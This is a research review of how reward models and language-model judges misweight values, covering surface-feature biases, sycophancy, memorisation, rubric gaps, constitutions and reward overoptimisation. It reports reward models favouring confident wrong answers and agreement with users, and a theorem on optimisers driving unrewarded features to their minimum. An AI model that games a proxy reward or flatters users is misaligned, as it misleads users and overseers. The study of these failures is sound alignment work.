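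Work on newer base models is less directly relevant. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models trained with the same pipeline, one starting from Llama 3.1 and two from different sizes of Qwen3. It used questions that each model could answer correctly and had a user suggest a wrong answer. Of the two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen went along with the wrong answer 24% of the time and Llama 31%. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 43% of the time, so size made more difference than family. The experiment confirms that the starting model matters under a modern pipeline, but it didn't test agency, communion or any similar trade-off between values.

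### Whose opinions get high scores?

A difference between base models shows that at least one departs from what people want, but not whose preferences it fails to reflect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers 60 demographic groups gave to 493 questions from American opinion surveys.

Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. The closer these percentages were to the distribution of a group's actual answers, the better the model was aligned with that group.

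How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how well they were matched was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. They also matched people on low incomes well, but matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect.

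Reward models may appear to match the opinions of low-income Southerners because a model that favors neither answer to a question will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10. A reward model that gives both answers the same score comes out at 50 to 50, which is 5 points from the first group and 40 from the second. People at the political extremes probably agree among themselves more than most groups do, so this could account for part of the ranking. The seven models are also old by now, since Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, and the study didn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the preference data.

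The stereotype tests give clearer evidence of a skew. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had models choose between two sensible continuations of a sentence, one fitting a stereotype and one contradicting it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured the gender stereotype and none favoured its opposite. For race, seven leaned towards the stereotype, seven leaned against it, and the rest showed no clear pattern. The seven that leaned against it were the highest-ranked on the benchmark. Averaging over all the categories hid these preferences. One leading model scored close to zero overall because its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes nearly cancelled its preference for stereotypes about gender and jobs.

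Christian and colleagues found a larger distortion in 2025 when they compared their ten reward models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had ranked about 7,500 things, people and ideas by comparing them in pairs. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking and around 6,600th in the models' average ranking. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and around 5,900th for the models. These differences are large, though the website's users weren't a representative sample and a bare phrase gives no context.

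The researchers suggest that this distortion comes mainly from the preference data rather than from pretraining. Developers train reward models to give low scores to harmful answers, and the names of minority groups appear disproportionately often in the examples that people reject. A reward model can then learn to mark down the name itself. If they are right, a better base model would not necessarily have prevented the distortion.

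### Different weights on shared values

None of these experiments found a value that was completely absent. Llama-based reward models score "love" very highly, only slightly below Gemma-based ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave five leading reward models short stories in which one action follows an unstated social norm and another breaks it. The models scored the norm-following action higher 88% to 95% of the time, which they couldn't have done if their rewards had lost most of ordinary morality.

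The base model therefore mainly passes on a set of weights. Some may be low enough to count as missing features, as may be the case for "Black people", which ranked 6,600th. A modest tilt from love towards freedom doesn't count as a missing feature. People themselves disagree about that trade-off, and the Oxford experiments don't show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to the right balance.

The difference between the two base models narrowed with more data, which supports the optimists. If 100,000 ordinary comparisons, not selected for the purpose, can remove most of it, then far fewer might be enough when chosen to vary agency and communion. The difference persisted in Qwen, which counts against the optimists, but that test was exploratory, used a single small model, and measured a trade-off that the data may barely have covered.

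Closing the gap would show that the choice of base no longer matters, but the rewards could still be wrong, because two models can converge on the same mistake. In the 2025 comparison with the website, the reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another but only 0.29 with the human ranking. Some of that shortfall must come from the crude question and the unusual sample, but some may be error that the models share.

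For the same reason, comparing base models can't reveal a flaw they all share. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all learned from text that neglects some consideration, all three would neglect it equally, and the researchers would see no difference to investigate. Averaging reward models built on different base models would leave the same gap.

### An experiment that could find an omission

A researcher could test for an omission directly by writing two complete plans for the woman who wants to move her elderly father into a care home. The plans would differ in only one sentence, which checks whether the father agrees in one plan and whether he has a parking permit in the other. People would read both carefully and choose one. If 88% chose the plan that checks for his consent, its score should be 2 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model that scored it only 0.1 points higher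 would be giving his consent about a twentieth of its proper weight.

One pair of plans proves little, so the researcher would need to test many situations and many ways of mentioning consent. The researcher would also need to check that the base model can tell the two plans in each pair apart. If it can, but the plans' scores barely differ, the feature is unidentified, and training on new comparisons that vary consent should raise its weight. If the scores still barely differ after plenty of such training, and the base model was frozen, the feature may be inexpressible.

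Running this test on reward models with different bases but identical comparisons would show whether the omission depends on the base. It would not show that the pretraining text was responsible, because Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning. Showing that would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with discussions of consent removed, and then training both on the same comparisons. Developers already filter pretraining text for safety reasons, so the method exists, although pretraining twice is expensive. If only the model pretrained on the unfiltered text learned to reward consent, the omission in the other would have come from pretraining. If neither did, the comparisons would be the first thing to check.

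## Do learned rewards track a value or the surface features that come with it?

The test with the two care-home plans would separate the father's consent from the features that usually come with it. In ordinary data, plans that check for consent may also be longer, politer or more cautious, and a reward model could learn to reward those qualities instead. Researchers have run similar tests with other values and with surface features such as length, formatting and flattery. The surface features often affected the scores more than people think they should.

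### Swapping the styles

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model learns a value from examples or a surface feature that comes with it. The model reads a list of one user's choices between AI assistants. Suppose the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally. Either avoiding harm or writing formally would then be enough to predict every choice.

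The test question then swaps the styles. One assistant avoids harm and writes informally, while the other puts justice first and writes formally. The model has to predict which one the user would pick. If it predicts the harm-avoiding assistant, it has followed the value rather than the style.

The researchers used 11 values and 20 pairs of surface preferences. Six of the values were moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, and crowdworkers had rated the surface preferences as shallow. The researchers set the choices in eight fields, such as healthcare and law. They tested nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta on 12,000 questions each, giving 5, 20 or 40 examples before each question.

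The models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and their scores ranged from 23% to 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. In Bradley-Terry terms, the average corresponds to giving the style 0.85 points more weight than the value. Adding examples made almost no difference, as one would expect, since every extra example linked the same two features. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model did better in only three of the five comparisons within a model family. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and the researchers noticed that the written reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

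A model can score low without making a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. The benchmark therefore measures inductive bias, meaning which explanation the model favors. Somebody who has chosen formal language 40 times in a row may simply like formal language, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. But the explicit instruction removed that ambiguity, and the models still mostly followed the style. They did well when told which value each option stood for, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out the value from the examples. People who knew the user's value in advance predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, which shows that the options were clear but not how well people would do on the test itself.

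This evidence is indirect for reward models, because the language models learned from examples in a prompt and nobody trained a reward on the choices. The two features also overlapped perfectly, whereas real preference data usually contain exceptions. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun on 2026 models. Newer models may well do better, but the benchmark gives little reason to expect it, since neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning helped.

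### What reward models learn from comparisons

Trained reward models show a milder form of the same problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to add one of these features while keeping the content roughly the same. It then rewrote those versions to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair carried any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

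The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases, and more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. On average, people slightly preferred responses with less of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models preferred responses with more of it (+0.36). Lists were an exception because both reward models and people strongly favoured them, so most of the reward models' preference for lists was correct.

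The training data explain part of the gap. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. That is a slight preference, and the reward models ended up with a much stronger one.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how little data it takes to make a reward model favor a format. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a public collection of about 72,000 answer pairs. Then they added a few pairs in which the winner had the format and the loser was the same answer without it. The table shows how often the trained model chose the formatted version of otherwise identical answers. An unbiased model would choose it close to 50% of the time.

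| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs at most were enough to create a strong bias, because the rest of the data never varied the format. The added pairs alone determined the format's weight, and they all favored the same format.

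The result is also encouraging for anyone trying to repair an omission. If a few hundred clean pairs can teach a reward model to score bold text higher, clean pairs might also teach it to give weight to the father's consent. Someone would first have to identify consent as a missing feature, and teaching it would probably take more pairs, because consent can be worded in many ways and bold text always looks the same.

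### Biases in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein et al., 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In one experiment, the models compared a wrong answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer that was either short or long. The oldest model was much more likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

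All five models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. They also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones, which could train a chatbot to sound confident when it is wrong.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected the scores, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. Rewards also rose or fell with how typical a text was of a particular language model. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

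Sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement with the user, was harder to identify because agreement is often right. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it. In the earlier test, where the user suggested a wrong answer, the same model agreed with the user 58% of the time.

Human preference data contain the same mixture. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three public collections on how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on chatbots'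 answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that people reward flattery. But when the user made an unsound moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contain many sound claims, raters can prefer agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on their choices can still learn to favor agreement itself.

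### How a surface feature hides a missing value

In the earlier example, security and tidy comments always varied together, so no amount of training could separate them. A surface feature can also keep a value out of the learned reward when the data contain examples where the two differ, because relying on the surface feature leaves the optimiser little error to correct.

In a made-up example, people always choose the plan that respects consent, and that plan is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. Training again changes each weight in proportion to the model's error, which is the probability the model gave to the rejected plan. That probability starts at 0.5 in every pair.

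If the hidden state encodes length much more strongly than consent, length gains weight first. The best the model can do with length alone is to give the longer plan a probability of 0.95. The error is then 0.05 in the ordinary pairs and 0.95 in the exceptions, so the average push on the weight for consent is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

This is about a fifth of the original 0.5, and half of it comes from the one pair in 20 where the shorter plan won. Given enough time, the model would still learn about consent from those exceptions.

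But a large network can also reduce the error by memorising the exceptions one by one. This removes half of the push towards consent. It also removes what held down the weight on length, so that weight grows until the ordinary pairs produce almost no error. The model then fits nearly every label in its training data while giving consent hardly any weight.

Experiments by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, fit this account. For each of two collections of comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained the same kind of reward model on each of 25 samples, with every comparison included in 20 samples and missing from five. If a model gets a comparison right only after training on it, it has memorised that comparison instead of learning a rule that covers it.

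On comparisons they had not seen, the models leaned towards answers that were longer, more complex and compliant with the request. They tended to memorise exceptions to these patterns. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised group included very brief winning answers, some only one word long. The models also had to memorise refusals, which is worrying because people sometimes want a refusal.

The models also learned how researchers had assembled the data. PRISM contains answers from 21 chatbots, and which chatbot wrote an answer was the strongest predictor of memorisation. In Community Alignment, models did worse on unseen comparisons from people with less formal education. Nearly all of these people came from a separate round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result.

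The study found associations but did not prove what caused them. Each comparison was missing from only five samples, so the estimates are noisy. The reward models had just one billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Repairs that work on the features they name

Each of the following repairs starts with a surface feature that somebody has already identified.

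Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which they had inserted the unwanted feature, such as jargon, into the losing answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrote winning answers in a plainer style before training. During training, they gave the original pair less weight whenever the rewrite changed the model's score a lot. They tested the resulting model on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where the worse answer has the more appealing style. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on those pairs.

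Fein and colleagues left the trained model alone and edited its hidden state, h. They averaged the hidden states of long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for length. The repair removes whatever part of h lies along it:

h_new = h − (p·h) p

The scalar head then computes the reward from h_new.

Developers can also subtract points for length directly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training a small chatbot against a leading reward model.

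| Repair | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pairs with the feature in the losing answer | Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length | Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery |
| Less weight on pairs that style decides | Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% in a small model and from 49.8% to 54.4% in a larger one | Both models remained close to chance on those pairs |
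| Removing a direction from the hidden state | The average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 among answers to the same prompt | Agreement with users who were wrong fell only at the cost of useful agreement or other losses |
| Subtracting points for length | Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens | Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% |

Most of these gains came with little loss of accuracy. Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the repaired models picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, they chose a correct answer 62.8% of the time, up slightly from 62.1% before the repair.

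Sycophancy is probably hard to remove from a reward model without also removing some of the reward for correctness, because the two overlap in the model's representations. Suppose the scalar head gives correctness a weight of 1 and agreement a weight of 0.5. If users are usually right, the direction that researchers find for agreement may also contain some correctness, say 0.6 on correctness and 0.8 on agreement. Removing that direction cuts a correct answer's lead over an equally agreeable wrong one from 1 point to 0.4. Fein and colleagues concluded that agreement overlaps with useful signals in this way.

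A repair can create a missing feature, because the head can no longer respond to anything that lies wholly along the removed direction. In one test, the reward models scored statements of low, medium or high confidence attached to their chosen answers. For one Qwen-based model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the confidence it favoured and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For the best Llama-based model, whose scores had responded sensibly to expressions of confidence, the same repair lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A half-strength repair avoided the damage.

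### Features that nobody named

Correcting for one surface feature can make another more pronounced. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while it got more trivia questions wrong. Training on the same reward model without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, so a chatbot trained to be brief drops its hedges.

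They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't settle this, because a chatbot trained on the repaired reward will produce different answers. Lamparth and Fein led both this study and the one on removing directions, so independent groups still need to check how common the effect is.

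Other studies support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues examined a reward model that its developers had retrained to remove several biases, but not format biases. After retraining, it chose bold text 77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%, but chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a repair to individual neurons that helped when length or exclamation marks favored the wrong answer, but did worse when the number of paragraphs favored it.

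Tools such as *UNMASK* (2026) and *RewardExplainer* (2026) search for surface features without being told which ones to look for, which could leave fewer unidentified. Once the features are known, Moya and colleagues need fewer ties to correct the model. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both of its answers equally, so they train only on the ties with the largest score gaps or the largest predicted benefit, and get similar results.

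The evidence is more hopeful for values that nobody named. Liu and colleagues' method changes only how much each existing comparison counts and adds no labels about safety. Yet the smaller model's safety score rose from 80.5% to 88.7% on RM-Bench and from 73.3% to 79.4% on RewardBench 2. The larger model gained 1.1 and 2.9 points, respectively. Some of these gains may reflect style differences within the safety tests. But the calculation about consent would also predict gains, since a surface feature that explains fewer labels leaves more error for the remaining features to correct.

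A repair during training could therefore raise the weight on the father's consent even if no one had thought of consent, as long as the comparisons vary it and people's choices respond to it. Removing a direction after training can't do this, because the head isn't retrained afterward.

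## Do language-model judges bring the written list back?

With a language-model judge, developers can give weight to the father's consent more directly, by writing "checks that the father agrees" into its rubric, the list of written criteria it follows. Unlike a hidden state, a rubric is a list that people can read, but developers may again forget to include things.

### From an answer to a score

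A judge's score depends on five choices. Developers write a prompt, attach a rubric, decide what material the judge receives, set a scale for its grades, and choose a rule that turns the grades into a reward. A common rule adds up the points for the criteria that an answer passes. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, a study of rubrics for financial research, write it as

s(y) = Σ wᵣ · [y passes r] / Σ wᵣ

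where y is the answer, wᵣ is the number of points for criterion r, and the bracket is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is the weighted sum θ·φ again, with the judge's verdicts as the features.

The following invented rubric compares two plans for the woman who wants to move her elderly father into a care home.

| Criterion | Points | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to sell the house | 40 | Pass | Pass |
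| Compares the costs of care homes | 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Gives a timetable | 20 | Pass | Fail |
| Checks that the father agrees | 10 | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Plan A wins even though the judge correctly marked that it doesn't include asking the father. Plan A would lose only if consent were worth more points than the timetable.

The other four choices can remove consent from the score altogether. The prompt may cover only the plan's clarity, or the rubric may have no line about consent. If the judge receives the plan but not the father's email refusing to move, a plan that falsely lists him as agreeing will pass. If the judge gives a single mark from 1 to 5, both plans may get a 5 and earn the same reward. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge gave 192 of 298 responses the top mark. The marks carried 1.56 bits of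 information per answer, out of a maximum of 2.32 (log₂ 5) for a five-point scale.

All of these failures can happen when the model understands consent perfectly well, so a more capable judge would not prevent them.

### An ordering agent with three criteria

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied such failures in their company's chat agent, which takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent fills a cart, answers questions, and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A language-model judge passed or failed each test conversation on three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalising the service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug.

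People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring types of problem, 15 of which had no matching criterion in the rubric. Eight of these were errors in keeping track of the order, such as adding an item to the cart that nobody had asked for. The other seven involved recovery after a conversation had gone wrong, safety (including allergens), and safeguards such as the confirmation step.

The judge wrote notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described an error in order confirmation or in the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". In one conversation, a test customer mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should have checked the cart for dairy first, but the judge filed this case under brand voice too.

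The judge had identified the missing features unprompted, but they had zero weight in the shipping decision. None of the 125 notes affected that decision, because the decision rule was not connected to the rubric scores. The rule failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check. A better rubric would therefore have changed nothing until somebody connected its scores to the rule.

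These figures come from one company's system, and the test conversations included an unusually large share of complicated orders. A keyword search sorted the notes by topic without checking whether each complaint was correct. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often other judges fail, although any judge whose rubric has a gap could misfile a problem in the same way.

The open-ended note also picked up what the list had left out. Developers could read such notes to find missing criteria. The researchers predict, but have not tested, that new criteria would mostly fix the labelling. To catch more of the errors that develop over several messages, the judge would also need to compare the cart before and after each message.

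### What the judge gets to see

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of withholding material from a judge by giving it the same answers twice, once alone and once with the documents that the answers had to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. The judge found nothing wrong in three runs when it received only this reply. When it also received the passages, it identified one that gave a price range.

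Three judges were tested on 1,100 factual claims and scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad items. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of judge mattered far less than access to the documents. Contradicting the source is an inexpressible feature for a judge that never sees the source, except where the model already knows the relevant facts.

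The researchers also had chatbots revise their answers using a judge's feedback, and a program or an answer key scored the results.

| Feedback before one revision | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
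| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| An accurate report of what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from a judge without the relevant material made the answers worse on the first two tasks, and the small drop in arithmetic was within the margin of error. On instruction following, the chatbots met 90 requirements they had previously missed but broke 331 they had already met. Repeating the process on a smaller set of responses lowered the score in every round, from 85% to 68% after three rounds.

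The instruction-following test was harsher than most real uses, because the judge was given the response but not the task. In a follow-up, the judge was also given the user's request, but without requirements such as length and format. This setup is close to how many companies use judges, since the rules a chatbot has to follow are often in a separate document. The judge's feedback still lowered the score by 8 points. Feedback from a second judge model did similar harm when that judge lacked the material, but improved results on all three tasks when it had the material.

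But giving a judge more material doesn't always help. A judge of news summaries scored 0.769 when it had the article, but 0.618 when researchers added a well-written human summary as a reference, probably because it flagged correct sentences that the reference didn't cover. Reference answers did help on questions with one right answer, but a care-home plan doesn't have one right answer. If a reference plan omitted consent, a judge might treat consent as unnecessary.

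Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions that they had written down beforehand, and only 32 met the threshold they had set. Their measurements therefore deserve more trust than the theory behind them, which treats a judge as a kind of thermostat.

### Who chooses the criteria?

A judge without a rubric still applies criteria, but they come from the model's defaults and nobody sees the list. When there is a rubric, whoever writes it chooses the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without a rubric on 1,147 pairs of answers. Many pairs were chosen because the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was longer.

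Without a rubric, Gemini 3 Pro picked the answer people preferred 57.3% of the time. That rose to 60.4% with a rubric it had written itself and to 82.5% with one that human experts had written from the request alone. Six other models also scored 25 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own.

One user asked what 120,000 would come to in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic and had no item for honesty about missing information, so the judge preferred an answer that invented a 3% rate. On about 80 safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% to 29% of the time with generated rubrics and 89% to 91% with the experts' rubrics, which specified when to refuse.

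Judges still made some errors when they had the experts' rubrics. Some noted that an answer failed an essential requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The benchmark also overstates how much a rubric helps in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately looked for misleading pairs.

Generated rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and generating more of them didn't help. Zhu and Lazar's models listed over 80% of the philosophers' points, which looks much better, but part of the difference probably comes from how strictly each study counted a match. In Lee and colleagues' study, five simple methods for generating rubrics covered 47% to 95% of finance experts' criteria when a generated criterion only had to check the same thing, but 13% to 46% when it also had to state the value the experts expected. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly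 reports that models captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained clinical criteria.

Moral criteria can be too loose in the same way. "Considers the father" might count as a match for "checks that the father agrees", but a plan could meet the first criterion just by choosing him a room with a nice view.

Coverage improves when developers put more work into the rubric. In Lee and colleagues' system, one model researches and writes each rubric with guidance from finance experts, and a model from a different company checks every item. On three benchmarks, its rubrics covered 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the experts' criteria by the strict count, compared with 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4% for a rubric written in one step. Without the checking, coverage on the first benchmark fell to 41.9%. Three in-house analysts who didn't know which rubric was which preferred the generated ones to the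 experts' originals. The checking model can look up a company's debts, but it has no comparable way to verify how much a father's consent should count.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes a procedure for finding omissions in a rubric. A model writes an answer that satisfies the current rubric, a reviewer lists what the answer is missing, and a further step turns the valid gaps into new criteria. This can find any gap the reviewer recognises, but if the reviewer is another language model, its defaults may limit what it recognises. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that when models revised rubrics without human labels, the rubrics drifted towards the revising model's own standard.

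### A constitution with 329 criteria

Some developers write much longer lists. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution, a document of principles that guides the training of its Claude models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an early test of how detailed such a document has to be. A model trained on one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved quite well, which suggests that the model had already learned much of what a longer list would contain. More specific principles gave developers better control over the behaviour those principles described.

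Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria. A judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers set the initial weights by fitting them to rankings that language models had made using the constitution as a guide.

The result is the best evidence so far for written lists. For one model, Google's Gemma, sycophancy had a positive weight in the fitted reward, although the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, this mistake would have been hard to find in the hidden state. Here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. After training with the penalty, the model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text not in the training data.

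One criterion deliberately measured only whether a model treated people differently because of characteristics such as gender, not which group it favoured. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias. Chatbots trained with the rubric-based rewards picked up little, because those rewards could not directly represent a preference for the stereotype.

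However, the experiments used only 89 of the 329 criteria. Many of the others described behaviour that rarely or never came up in the test prompts, so the data contained little evidence about their weights. Listing a feature therefore doesn't guarantee that the data can identify its weight. Gaebler and colleagues also warn that any behaviour missing from the list remains outside direct control, and that training may exploit the gap.

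Writing a value down seems to matter most where models start out weak. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models under four constitutions and scored them on four principles of medical ethics. Scores for justice and respect for patient autonomy (the principle closest to the father's consent) started lower and changed the most. Scores for doing good for the patient started near the top of the scale and barely changed. No constitution improved all four scores.

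Even a longer document may not settle what to do when its values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a catalogue of 3,307 values to generate more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. Twelve models gave strongly divergent answers to over 70,000 of them. The researchers then gave three judges OpenAI's full published specification for its models and asked whether answers complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Sometimes very different answers all passed, so the specification did not determine which was best.

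A rubric may ask for both safety and brevity without ranking them. A judge that picks a winner in such a case supplies the missing ranking without declaring it, which *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls "silent value completion." Developers can add rules to settle these cases, but the work grows quickly. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a document of more than 300 lines on harassment alone.

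### Words that people read differently

Even when a value is on the list, a judge may apply only one of its meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model can settle on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion that people would normally have about it. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Developers can specify which they mean, but borderline cases will remain, and a judge that has to answer yes or no will label each of them either harmful or not harmful.

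Suppose the father has early dementia and agrees to the move one day but refuses the next. Some people would say he has consented, and others would want to ask him again with a doctor present. A judge grading whether the plan "respects the father's wishes" has to pass or fail it, and the reward will reflect whichever interpretation of that phrase the judge used.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. They argue that tightening the wording until the judges agree could make things worse, because developers might mistake one defensible reading for the only correct one. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this causes harm. They also accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. As a safeguard, they describe testing each case against several paraphrases of the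 same policy and sending it to people if the verdicts differ.

Human labellers have to interpret these words too, but when several label the same case, the data records their disagreements. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They warn that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language-model judges could close off other ways for people to contest the values built into a model.

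A written document can keep some of that disagreement visible if its drafters record it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that when people can't agree on a provision, the constitution should include the minority's wording alongside the main one. Readers could then see whether the same group kept losing, which they couldn't tell from the winning text alone. The record would still lack any objection that nobody raised during drafting.

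## Is a nearly complete reward good enough once it is optimised?

A reward that gives too little weight to one feature can still rank most answers correctly. If developers used it only to grade what a chatbot already writes, the error would matter in the few cases that depend on that feature. But developers also train chatbots to score as high as possible, and one way to score higher is to give up something the reward barely counts in exchange for something it counts fully. The reward is a proxy for what people want, and overoptimisation means raising that proxy past the point where the true value starts to fall.

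### What happens to features outside the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a simple version of this exchange. People care about L features of the world, which the paper calls attributes. Their utility, U(s), rises with every feature of the state s. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only J of these features, with J < L. Resources are scarce, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every feature. Each feature i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

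The model also assumes that U, C and the proxy are continuous, that the proxy rises with each feature it contains, and that the proxy's definition never changes. The robot moves only through feasible states and, given unlimited time, raises the proxy as high as possible, with no other link to what people want.

By Theorem 1, if the robot settles in a state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every feature k outside the proxy

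so everything the designers left out ends at its floor. To see why, suppose a left-out feature ended above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy. This would free some resources to spend on a feature inside the proxy, and the proxy would rise. So s* was not the highest point, and the robot would not have settled there.

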